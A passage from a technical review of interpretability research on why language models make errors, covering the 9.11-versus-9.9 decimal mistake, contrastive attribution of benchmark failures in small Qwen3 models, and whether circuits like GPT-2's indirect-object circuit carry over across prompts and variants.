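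A third explanation, given in the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model says "9.11 > 9.9" because it splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11" and then compares the final tokens, 11 and 9. This fits an example in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. But in an example from *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a smaller model compares 8.11 with 8.9 correctly by first rewriting 0.9 as 0.90. In Sandoval's table, too, comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers would give the wrong answer for all five pairs, but Llama got three right. The explanation accounts well for the errors but also predicts errors that the models didn't make, so something else must determine when the splitting leads to a wrong answer.

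The order of the numbers could have contributed to the error. Sandoval's prompts always put 9.8 first, so a preference for the second number would produce the same answer. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that two other models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose the second number when comparing numbers in different notations. Such a preference can't fully explain Llama-3.1-8B's behavior, since it answered correctly on 8.7 and 8.12 with the larger number first. Still, swapping the numbers would have been an easy way to check whether order mattered.

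Sandoval reports the attention repair only for Llama-3.1-8B, so the evidence from other models is limited to how often they make the mistake. For versions trained to follow instructions, Sandoval gives error rates of 70% for Llama-3.1-70B, 25% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Gemma-2B. With that training, Gemma-2B's rate fell from 80% to 5%, while Llama's rose slightly. These figures are shaky, because Sandoval describes ten runs per model, which can't produce a rate of 25% or 5%.

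### Whether the two accounts compete

The Bible-verse account and the attention account could describe different stages of one computation. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model compares two-digit whole numbers. An attention head had a large effect on the answer, and twelve neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 carried out the comparison. If Llama does something similar with decimals, the attention in layer 10 might affect how strongly verse and date neurons in later layers influence the comparison. This would also fit the format result, because both prompts contain the same digits but attention may carry forward different information.

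If that account is right, repairing layer 10 should make some of the suspect neurons less active. Sandoval doesn't report measuring this, but did use Transluce's software to find ten neurons that respond to "9.11" and compare them across formats. The most active neuron's activation was 1.68 in the working format and 1.80 in the failing one, and the other nine differed by 0.06 to 0.12. Differences this small can't by themselves explain the wrong answers unless the margin between the right and wrong answers was very narrow.

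Steering eight neurons that were more active in the chat format didn't correct the answer either. Sandoval concludes that the same neurons contribute to both right and wrong answers, so removing the error would break correct comparisons. The result is equally compatible with these neurons having little to do with the error. The comparison between formats is also unclear, because the question-and-answer prompt is the working example in the appendix but always fails according to the main text.

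A later paper, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), found a smaller role for attention heads in another arithmetic mistake, where models write a plus for a minus or the reverse, for example in determinants. Ablating the most influential head reduced the wrong sign's lead by 0.17 logits on average and changed none of 147 answers. Ablating several MLP layers together reduced the lead by 2.52 logits. Wrong signs may well arise differently from wrong decimal comparisons, and Sandoval also found that one head was not enough. But the result is a reason not to assume that attention heads compare the decimals just because changing attention changes the answer.

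### Correcting an answer through the wrong concept

Suppressing the verse neurons could correct the answer even if Llama doesn't generally confuse decimals with verses. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined why language models fail to balance parentheses in code. It found that many attention heads and neurons make their own predictions, and that errors occur when the faulty ones outweigh the sound ones. If number comparison works in a similar way, many small contributions add up to produce the wrong answer, and removing any one of them may be enough to correct it when the margin is narrow. The verse neurons would then be a cause of this answer, in the sense that the model would have answered correctly without them, but they might play no part in other wrong comparisons.

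A user of Monitor described a similar repair in a comment on Transluce's launch announcement. Llama had answered that the letter r occurs zero times in "berry". Monitor showed groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed these neurons, Llama correctly answered two. The association with rupees is a plausible explanation of this one output, but it is unlikely to explain why language models miscount letters in general.

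Models also make errors with numbers that look nothing like verses or dates. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. Its error rate was 3% when the tens differed, 6% when the units differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) tested whether models could pick which of two test tubes was closer to a required concentration. If the target is 785 parts per million, a tube with 791 is much closer than one with 685, but 685 shares more digits with the target. All the models sometimes chose by shared digits, and the Llama-3.1 models did so substantially more than the others. These results suggest that the models treat numbers partly as strings of characters. That might also contribute to the 9.11 error, although comparing 9.8 and 9.11 digit by digit from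 the left would give the right answer.

To show that verses matter for the class, an investigator could suppress the same neurons on a random sample of wrong decimal comparisons and, as a control, suppress an equal number of active neurons with unrelated labels. The investigator would also need to check whether the result depends on the method of suppression. The blog post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports that, in a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, setting one attention head to zero cut a latent's activity by 57%, while replacing the head with its average activity raised the latent's activity by 7%.

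## Wrong tokens on everyday benchmarks

Both investigations of the 9.11 error started from one famous question, whereas *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied one token-level method to ordinary failures on four standard benchmarks. The failures came from Qwen3 models with public weights and 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as a ban on commas. GAIA2 tests the model as an agent in simulated apps, MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus contains short programming tasks.

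### One token instead of another

A token usually gets a high logit for several reasons, many of which have nothing to do with the mistake. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of GPT-2, an early language model, continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Common attribution methods often pick out the preceding word, "from", because it is followed by a verb ending in "-ing". That doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig compared "barking" with each alternative and found that "dog" favoured it over "crying", while "stop" favoured it over "walking". The same output can therefore have several correct explanations, depending on which alternative it is compared with.

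Tan and colleagues apply this to errors. The quantity they explain is the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a correct alternative:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(correct alternative)

Under the softmax formula, the wrong token is e^Δℓ times as likely as the alternative, where Δℓ is the wrong token's logit minus the alternative's. A difference of 2 therefore makes the wrong token about 7.4 times as likely. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves this ratio unchanged.

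In one IFEval prompt, the user asks for a Japan itinerary in a Shakespearean style and adds, "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. Tan and colleagues chose "and" as the alternative, so Δℓ is the logit of the comma minus the logit of "and".

They used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, to divide this difference, Δℓ, among the tokens of the prompt and the answer so far. Each token gets a score, which is positive if the token supports the comma and negative if it supports "and".

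Suppose, with invented numbers, that Δℓ is 2.0, with scores of +1.6 for "halls", +0.7 for "land", −0.2 for "not", −0.1 for "commas" and zero for everything else. If "commas" had scored −3 instead, the total would have been −0.9, and "and" would have ranked above the comma. In the real heatmaps, "commas" had no negative score in the 0.6B model but a clearly negative one in Qwen3-4B. Tan and colleagues conclude that the smaller model gave the word too little weight.

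### How far to trust the scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't naturally handle one step in language models, where an attention head multiplies a weight (how much to take from an earlier token) by a value (what to take). In 2 × 3 = 6, setting either number to zero makes the result zero, so there is no obvious way to divide the 6 between them. AttnLRP, the variant that Tan and colleagues used, gives half to each. An older variant, CP-LRP, gives everything to the value.

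Halving the score at each multiplication makes the scores depend on the order of the arithmetic. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Yet both orders always produce the same output, and setting any one of the three numbers to zero changes that output by 24.

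You et al. also removed words one at a time from texts given to BERT, an older language model, and compared the results with both variants. CP-LRP matched the results better. Tan et al. found little difference between the variants on the failures they studied. Removing words one at a time would have been very slow for them, because it takes a separate run for every token and their GAIA2 inputs averaged 12,374 tokens.

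AttnLRP also doesn't guarantee that the scores add up to Δℓ, although they do in the invented example. A heatmap therefore shows only approximately which words raised Δℓ and which lowered it.

### Which failures the method could analyse

The method needs a specific wrong token and a specific alternative, and most failures don't come with either. Tan and colleagues looked for them in several steps:

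1. Four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) each pick the first token at which the output departs from a correct path. If at least two agree, people check the choice.
2. The researchers look through the failing model's ten most likely tokens at that point for a substitute. If none is suitable, they look at a stronger Qwen3 model's top ten, and failing that, they choose a token by hand.
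3. The substitute has to put the model back on a correct path.
4. The wrong token has to lead the substitute by more than 1 logit, which makes it at least 2.7 times as likely. This guards against rounding effects, which can shift a difference by about 0.5.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | about 55 |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 51 |
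| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | about 37 |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | about 53 |
| Total | 926 | 21.2% | about 196 |

The total is approximate because the paper's figures aren't fully consistent. For example, the exclusions listed for each step would leave 13.5% of the IFEval failures, not 20.8%.

The first step is fairly reliable if small differences in position are acceptable. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the four models agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases, but on the exact token in only 56% to 74%. A heatmap explains the choice made at a single position, so if that position is off by three tokens, the heatmap could explain a choice that wasn't the mistake.

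The search for a substitute ruled out about two thirds of the failures on each of IFEval and GAIA2. On EvalPlus, the largest loss (43.3%) came from failures in which nobody could identify the first wrong token.

These exclusions matter because they are related to why the model failed. If changing one token leads the model to the right answer, it could evidently do the rest of the task. A model that doesn't know how to solve a problem will usually go wrong again after the substitution, and so will one whose answer goes wrong gradually over several steps. The filter removes most such failures, along with answers that never end and choices that were nearly tied. The remaining failures are roughly those in which the model strongly favoured one wrong token and could have recovered from it. A method that explains single tokens is likely to look better on these than on all 926 failures.

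Tan and colleagues tested whether the choice of substitute affects the explanation. They tried three other substitutes for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the error stayed the same. This suggests that the choice doesn't much affect explanations of the failures that passed the filter, but it doesn't explain what caused the roughly 730 that didn't pass.

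### Too little weight, too much weight, or no clue

Tan and colleagues then read the heatmaps by hand. They recorded an underweighted relevant token if a relevant word such as "commas" had too little influence, and an overweighted irrelevant token if a misleading or meaningless one had too much. In one EvalPlus task, Qwen3-0.6B had to return the even digits between two numbers a and b, given in either order. It began the range with "(a" instead of the correct "(min", and an earlier "(a" in the prompt had a high score in the heatmap.

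When the heatmap offered no explanation, they built an attribution graph showing how the scores pass from layer to layer. Some failures remained unexplained even then. The number of cases that went on to the second round of labelling, where annotators chose between the patterns, gives an idea of how many:

| Benchmark | Cases labelled | Explained by heatmap or graph | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 21 | 18 | 3 |
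| EvalPlus | 34 | 24 | 10 |
| MATH | 16 | 5 | 11 |

On GAIA2, as on IFEval and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone was enough in most cases. Underweighting was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Overweighting was also frequent on EvalPlus and GAIA2, often together with underweighting. The clearest breakdown covers 20 IFEval failures of the 0.6B model, of which 14 involved underweighting alone, one overweighting alone, and five both. The researchers otherwise switched off reasoning on this benchmark, but when they let the model reason before answering, the split was similar (11, two and six of 19 failures).

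If the proportions in the table hold for all the usable pairs, the method explains about 18% of the IFEval failures collected, 14% of those on EvalPlus and 13% on MATH. MATH had by far the largest share of usable pairs but the smallest share of explained failures. In one unexplained MATH case, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and continued with the digit "0" instead of "1". The heatmap can't explain this mistake because the model made it in the arithmetic, not in reading the prompt.

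Underweighting was present in 19 of the 20 IFEval cases. If that proportion holds for all the usable cases, then by the same calculation underweighting is present in between 20% and 99% of all IFEval failures, depending on how many of the failures that the filter removed also involved it.

The labels also depend on judgement. Before two annotators discussed the definitions, they agreed on the pattern in 7 of 18 IFEval cases, 2 of 5 MATH cases and 7 of 12 EvalPlus cases. Afterwards, they agreed in 20 of 24 EvalPlus cases. The discussion helped them apply the categories more consistently, but people can agree on a label that doesn't correspond to a real cause. Outsiders can't easily check the labels, because Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, the study's code release, doesn't include the failures.

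### Masking the words behind an error

Tan and colleagues also tested the scores on 60 randomly chosen failures across the four benchmarks. They masked the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Failures in which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
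| Gradient (a simpler attribution method) | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This is good evidence that the highest-scoring words support the error. With no exceptions in 60 cases, the 95% upper bound on the exception rate is about 5%, at least among failures that passed the filter. But the gradient method also changed the model's choice in nearly every case, although Tan and colleagues consider its scores less faithful. A wrong token may be fairly easy to replace, and masking random words would have helped to show how easy. Tan and colleagues also counted a case as fixed when the wrong token was no longer the top choice, even if another wrong token replaced it.

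A more basic limitation is that masking can confirm only that a word had too much influence, because it removes words that push towards the error. The most common diagnosis was that a relevant word had too little influence. To test this, someone would have to strengthen the influence of "commas" inside the network and see whether the model stopped writing them. Tan and colleagues also chose the masked words separately for each failure, so the result doesn't show that one repair would work on held-out failures.

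### Larger models and later training

If failures share a cause, the same change might also accompany their disappearance. Tan and colleagues gave the 0.6B model's IFEval failures to the 1.7B and 4B models. In most cases, the larger models ranked the correct alternative above the wrong token. The scores for the instruction (such as the ban on commas) were zero or slightly positive overall in the smallest model and clearly negative in the larger ones. The scores for the rest of the request and for the answer so far also became more negative. In the cases the larger models still got wrong, the scores barely changed with size.

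Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons, but part of the result follows from the method. When a model corrects an error, Δℓ becomes negative, and the scores must become more negative overall because they add up to roughly Δℓ. The location of the change is the informative part. If the small model had neglected the instruction, we would expect a clear shift there. The comparison also favours the larger models, because the researchers selected prompts on which the small model failed and took some of the substitutes from a larger model's top ten.

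They ran a similar analysis on Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published checkpoints from its training. They collected failures at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and followed the same cases through later checkpoints. Δℓ fell steadily. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between steps 8,000 and 10,000, mainly for the request and the answer so far, while the score for the instruction declined more gradually. So if neglect of the instruction was the common cause of these failures, correcting it was only part of what made them disappear.

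### A shared cause or a shared description

The description "the model underweights a relevant token" could fit nearly any error of this kind. By definition, the wrong token has a higher logit than the right one, so if the scores roughly add up to the difference between the two logits, the words supporting the right answer had too little influence compared with those supporting the wrong one. An annotator can describe that as too little weight on one side or too much on the other. The description is still useful when it identifies a specific word, because a developer then knows which part of the prompt to rewrite. But it doesn't explain why the word had so little influence, and the reason may differ from one error to another.

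Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found such differences in failures much like the one with the comma. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to answer 2,500 prompts in one word, such as "The capital of France is", with an instruction not to use the expected word. Under greedy decoding it used the forbidden word on 624 of them. Rana compared the probability of that word with and without the instruction:

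- In 27.2% of the failures, the instruction made the forbidden word more likely.
- In 32.9%, it made little difference, lowering the probability by at most 0.1.
- In 39.9%, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough.

All three could look like underweighting on a heatmap. The forbidden word in the instruction would have a positive score in the first case, near zero in the second, and slightly negative in the third. The three cases may also need different repairs. Rana suggests describing the forbidden word without naming it, which might help when the name prompts the mistake but probably not when the instruction is too weak. Nobody has tested this on these prompts yet.

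The comma example may belong to the first group. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues report that AttnLRP gave relatively high importance to "not allowed" and "commas" in this prompt, although their main text describes "commas" as underweighted. Both can be true if "commas" had a positive score, but then the ban would have made a comma more likely, and "underweighted" would be a misleading name for the problem.

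Rana also measured how specific a suspected cause was to failures, which Tan and colleagues did not do for the small model. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of the failures, but also in 92.6% of the successes. About 24% of the prompts with this attention pattern were failures, almost the same as the 25% among all prompts. An increase in the forbidden word's probability was more specific to failures, occurring in 12.8% of the successes, but it occurred in only about a quarter of the failures. An earlier version of Rana's paper had classified the failures without comparing them with the successes.

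The same gap affects another attempt by Tan and colleagues to find groups of failures with a common mechanism. They took 23 failures that the heatmaps hadn't explained and clustered them by how the score at the final position built up across the layers, which gave groups of 13, 7 and 3. They then clustered the same failures by where the score came from, such as other words or the marker that opens the text. These groups matched the first set no better than chance (an adjusted Rand index of −0.004, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). They concluded that no single way of clustering captures the variety of failures.

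They did find one regularity across nearly all of the 23 failures. The largest shifts in where the score came from occurred late in the network, typically between layers 20 and 26 of 28, so they recommend aiming repairs at the last six to eight layers. In Rana's model, which also has 28 layers, the forbidden word became likely only from about layer 22. Without the instruction, this happened in much the same way whether or not the model obeyed the instruction when it was added. These models may therefore settle on most tokens in the late layers, whether those tokens are right or wrong.

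One of the graphs also suggests that a simpler description can cover more cases. A prompt told Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request word for word and then answer it, putting suggested names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" where it should have opened a bracket. The graph shows that contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 put "First" ahead, despite a jump in support for the bracket at layer 16. But "First" is also the next word in the prompt, so the model probably just kept copying. Someone could test that explanation on hundreds of new prompts without building another graph.

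## Whether the circuit behind one answer holds for other prompts of the same task

Research on whether an internal explanation carries over from one prompt to another has mostly used tasks that models usually get right. The best known is indirect object identification, in which a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Four years later, researchers still disagree about whether the model has one circuit for the task or many.

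### The reference circuit

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Three groups of attention heads do most of the work:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last word, "to". They read that record and turn the attention of the name-mover heads away from both mentions of John.
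3. Name-mover heads also act at "to". They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues paired each prompt with a version containing three unrelated names, which has no right answer. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on the altered prompt and measured how far Mary's lead over John fell. They then worked back towards the input, looking for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had found. They also tested the heads' supposed roles. When they simulated a name-mover head attending to a name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

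The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The negative name-movers lower the logits of the names they attend to, which reduces Mary's lead. The backup name-movers copy the right name only when someone ablates the ordinary name-movers, so an ablation can activate heads that contributed little to the original answer.

Wang and colleagues measured these effects as averages over many prompts, which they generated from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit was higher than the other name's 99.3% of the time, and 3.56 higher on average. The averages show which heads matter for the task as a whole, but not whether the model uses the same heads in the same way on every prompt.

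### What faithfulness measures

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check how much of the model's performance remains. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, express the result as a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (circuit score − empty score) / (full model score − empty score)

Each score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The empty score is measured with the circuit ablated along with the rest of the model. As an invented example, suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit alone scores 2.7, and the empty score is −0.5. The faithfulness is then (2.7 − (−0.5)) / (3.5 − (−0.5)) = 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. Faithfulness exceeds 1 if the circuit scores higher than the full model, and it is negative if the circuit scores lower than the empty score.

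Researchers usually report the average over a set of prompts. An average of 0.8 might mean the circuit recovers 80% of the lead on every prompt, or all of it on 80% of the prompts and none on the rest.

Automated methods for finding circuits also average over prompts during the search. They estimate how much each edge (a connection between two components) contributes on each prompt, average the estimates, and keep enough of the highest-ranked edges for the circuit to reach a chosen faithfulness score, usually at least 0.8. This procedure returns one circuit however varied the prompts are.

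Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks to show what can go wrong. The tasks were arithmetic, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, where a prompt lists what several boxes contain and then asks about one of them. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from the 9.11 investigations, and kept the top 5% of edges each time.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
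|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two rows show that neither task's circuit works for the other task, so the last row alone doesn't show that the model handles both with one mechanism. The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 15% are shared only with the arithmetic circuit, 55% only with the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

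The same thing could happen with a class of failures. If the 200 wrong years in the earlier example had two internal causes, a search over all 200 at once might return a single circuit that was faithful to the whole class. Its high score would not show that some of the errors need a different repair from the others.

### Circuits that depend on the wording

A single task may also involve more than one mechanism. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every indirect object prompt that a model answered correctly. To find which signals from earlier components made a head attend to a token, they removed the signals one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the attention dropped below a threshold. They then did the same for the heads that sent those signals. The circuits traced in GPT-2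 small had about 85 components and 154 connections on average.

They then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to the order of the names. In the example above, the right answer is the first name in the sentence, a pattern called ABBA. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store", the right answer is the second name (BABA). In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed a larger number of small clusters that depended on the wording of the sentence, such as whether it began with "While" or "Then". The features of a prompt that affect the circuit therefore vary between models, and an investigator can't safely guess them.

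One of Wang and colleagues' name-mover heads, head 9 in layer 9, appears in both of GPT-2's clusters but receives very different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, four other heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions are tentative, since a language model both wrote and graded them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the test for having a meaningful description. But Franco and colleagues measured the difference between the signals without using the descriptions.

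How far an explanation generalises therefore depends on how much detail it includes. The claim that a name-mover head copies the right name seems to hold for both orders, but an account of how that head finds the name may hold for only one.

### Testing a circuit on other versions of the task

The clusters show that the circuits differ, but Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one cluster would work on prompts from another. Rai and colleagues ran such transfer tests. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity (three people instead of two), the syntax (passive instead of active) or the subject matter (letters instead of names). They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 held-out prompts from another variant and compared its faithfulness with that of the other variant's own circuit. If the transferred circuit was less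 faithful by more than the sampling noise, they counted the transfer as a failure.

| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The pairs come from GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. About three quarters of them are from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some entity-binding circuits did much worse on other prompts. In Qwen, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, every circuit transferred.

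A one-way transfer has at least two possible explanations. One variant may need everything the other needs and more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the two-number circuit didn't work for adding three. Or the variants may use different mechanisms that share some parts. The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction, about 5% of the total, are the best evidence for different mechanisms.

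Counting each direction separately, the circuit transferred in 172 of 272 tests, or 63%. These results show that a circuit can be faithful on hundreds of held-out prompts of one form and much less faithful when the form changes, so held-out prompts from the same template are a weak test of a claim about the whole task. The 63% isn't an estimate of how often circuits transfer in general, because the researchers designed the variants themselves.

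### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for a circuit. Their method works as follows:

1. For each prompt, score how much every edge contributed to the answer. GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges and Llama about a million.
2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
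3. Compress each of these records to 20 numbers and run a standard clustering program on them.
4. Find a circuit for each cluster separately.
5. Test every circuit on held-out prompts of all kinds, to see whether different circuits explain different prompts.

As a control, they also split the prompts at random and found a circuit for each random group.

When the data mixed two tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one of them. In GPT-2 small, the method divided a mixture of indirect object and sequence completion prompts into seven clusters. The circuits for one task had high faithfulness on that task and close to zero faithfulness on almost all prompts from the other. Circuits from the random groups worked about equally well on all prompts.

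The method worked less well on variants of a single task. For the seven pairs without transfer, it still put most prompts from the two variants into different clusters. All the indirect object prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts were in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The circuits then divided the prompts clearly in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, while random splits produced a visible division in two. For the 129 pairs with some transfer, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

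The researchers also told the program how many variants these tests contained, because it otherwise split the data into too many groups. An investigator with a set of unexplained failures wouldn't know this number. The method is probably most useful for separating failures with very different causes.

The last step is still worth copying. Tan and colleagues clustered 23 unexplained failures in two ways and got different groupings, but the clustering could not show which was better. Finding a circuit for each group and testing it on the other groups might have shown this.

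### Different circuits that do the same thing

A search for a circuit may give different results even when the model is doing the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a copying task. The model reads a random sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the beginning of the sequence again. It should continue with the word that came next the first time.

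The study varied only how common the words were in the training data. It used four kinds of prompts, from rare words to very common ones, and a fifth with a natural mixture. The search for a circuit started from the whole model and cut edges whose removal hardly changed the output. The study ran this search three times on each kind of prompt, with newly sampled words each time, for each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

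Most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words would have appeared if the researchers had repeated the search for the same word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits for different frequencies shared on average 36.6% of their combined edges, while two circuits for the same frequency shared 38.5%. A study with one circuit per condition could easily have mistaken the difference between its circuits for an effect of word frequency.

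The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. In the largest model, their accuracy was 88% at the frequency used to find them and 86% at the others. When Bayat Makou and colleagues took edges that appeared in only one frequency's circuits and added them to a common core, accuracy at the other frequencies rose 97% as much as it did at the original one. Results were broadly similar on a second task, subject–verb agreement.

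The size of the common core depends on how it is defined. The edges that the search selected in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges selected in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuit's performance in the four models above 70 million parameters. Larger models probably have more interchangeable routes for the same information, and the search keeps some of them more or less by chance.

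A test that never detects a difference would also produce these results, so the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it had to use a memorised pairing. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The same search and transfer tests detected the difference.

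They also found that some tests make circuits look better than they are. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the strictest core by 85 percentage points. A transfer test run this way could succeed because of connections outside the proposed explanation.

The result applies to a narrow change in the input. Copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one, so a different method for each would have been surprising. Changing the order of the names or the position of the queried item, however, changes what the model has to compute. The strongest evidence for a single mechanism therefore comes from the kind of change that gave the least reason to expect several.

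### How many circuits one task can have

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits for the same task that differed as much as possible. They looked for sets of edges in GPT-2 small that could do the indirect object task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one set, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of about 32,500 in the model. Both gave the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, different random starting points gave nearly the same result, with 20 edges in common. With another search method, changing only the names in the prompts led to different circuits.

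Chen and colleagues conclude that the model supports many distinct mechanisms for the same task during normal operation. Their results clearly show that many small parts of the model can do the task alone, but it is less clear whether the intact model uses each of them as a separate mechanism. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model scored 46%, no better than chance, although it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were a complete alternative in the intact model, we might expect it to do the task after the first was removed. The 96 edges that the circuits share may be essential, or the two circuits may be parts of one larger computation.

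The smallest circuit they found raises a similar doubt. It has three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10 and then to the output, and it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as a negative name-mover, one that reduces the right name's lead in the full model. A plausible explanation is that the head, cut off from the signals that direct its attention, attends roughly evenly to the whole sentence and lowers the logit of every name in it. John occurs twice, so the logit for John would fall further than the one for Mary. The three edges would then solve the task by a trick, and studying them would reveal little about how the intact model solves it.

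Chen and colleagues also tested whether any part of the circuit is necessary. With the three edges banned, their search found no accurate circuit for indirect object prompts in general, but it did find accurate ones when they separated ABBA prompts from BABA prompts. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that name order matters in GPT-2 small. But separating the prompts also makes the task easier. If the right answer is always the first name, a circuit can succeed by copying that name, without detecting which name is repeated.

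Whether repeated searches agree on a common core also depends on the method. Chen and colleagues took the older method used in the Pythia study and varied the order in which it considered heads for removal. When they replaced the removed activity with activity from an altered prompt, 174 of the 608 edges used in any run (29%) appeared in every run. When they set the removed activity to zero, for the same model and task, 302 of 6,951 edges (4%) did.

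### A core of shared latents

Attribution graphs also vary between prompts. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied graphs that explain why a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's internal activity, gives a high or low score. They compared the graphs of 100 prompts for each of four concepts (toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness) in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

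The graphs differed in their less important parts, but the latents that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a randomly chosen latent. Palit and colleagues interpret this as a common core shared by many different circuits. However, the random baseline is easy to exceed, because most latents are rarely active and a latent that appears in very few graphs could hardly be among the best predictors for the whole set.

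The most informative latent for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was almost equally active on positive and negative texts, so it probably responds to something the texts have in common, such as being film reviews. One of the latents for reasoning was more specific, appearing in the graphs of 71 prompts that required reasoning and none that required only recall. But it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may detect the form of the question rather than the reasoning.

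### When a difference between circuits matters

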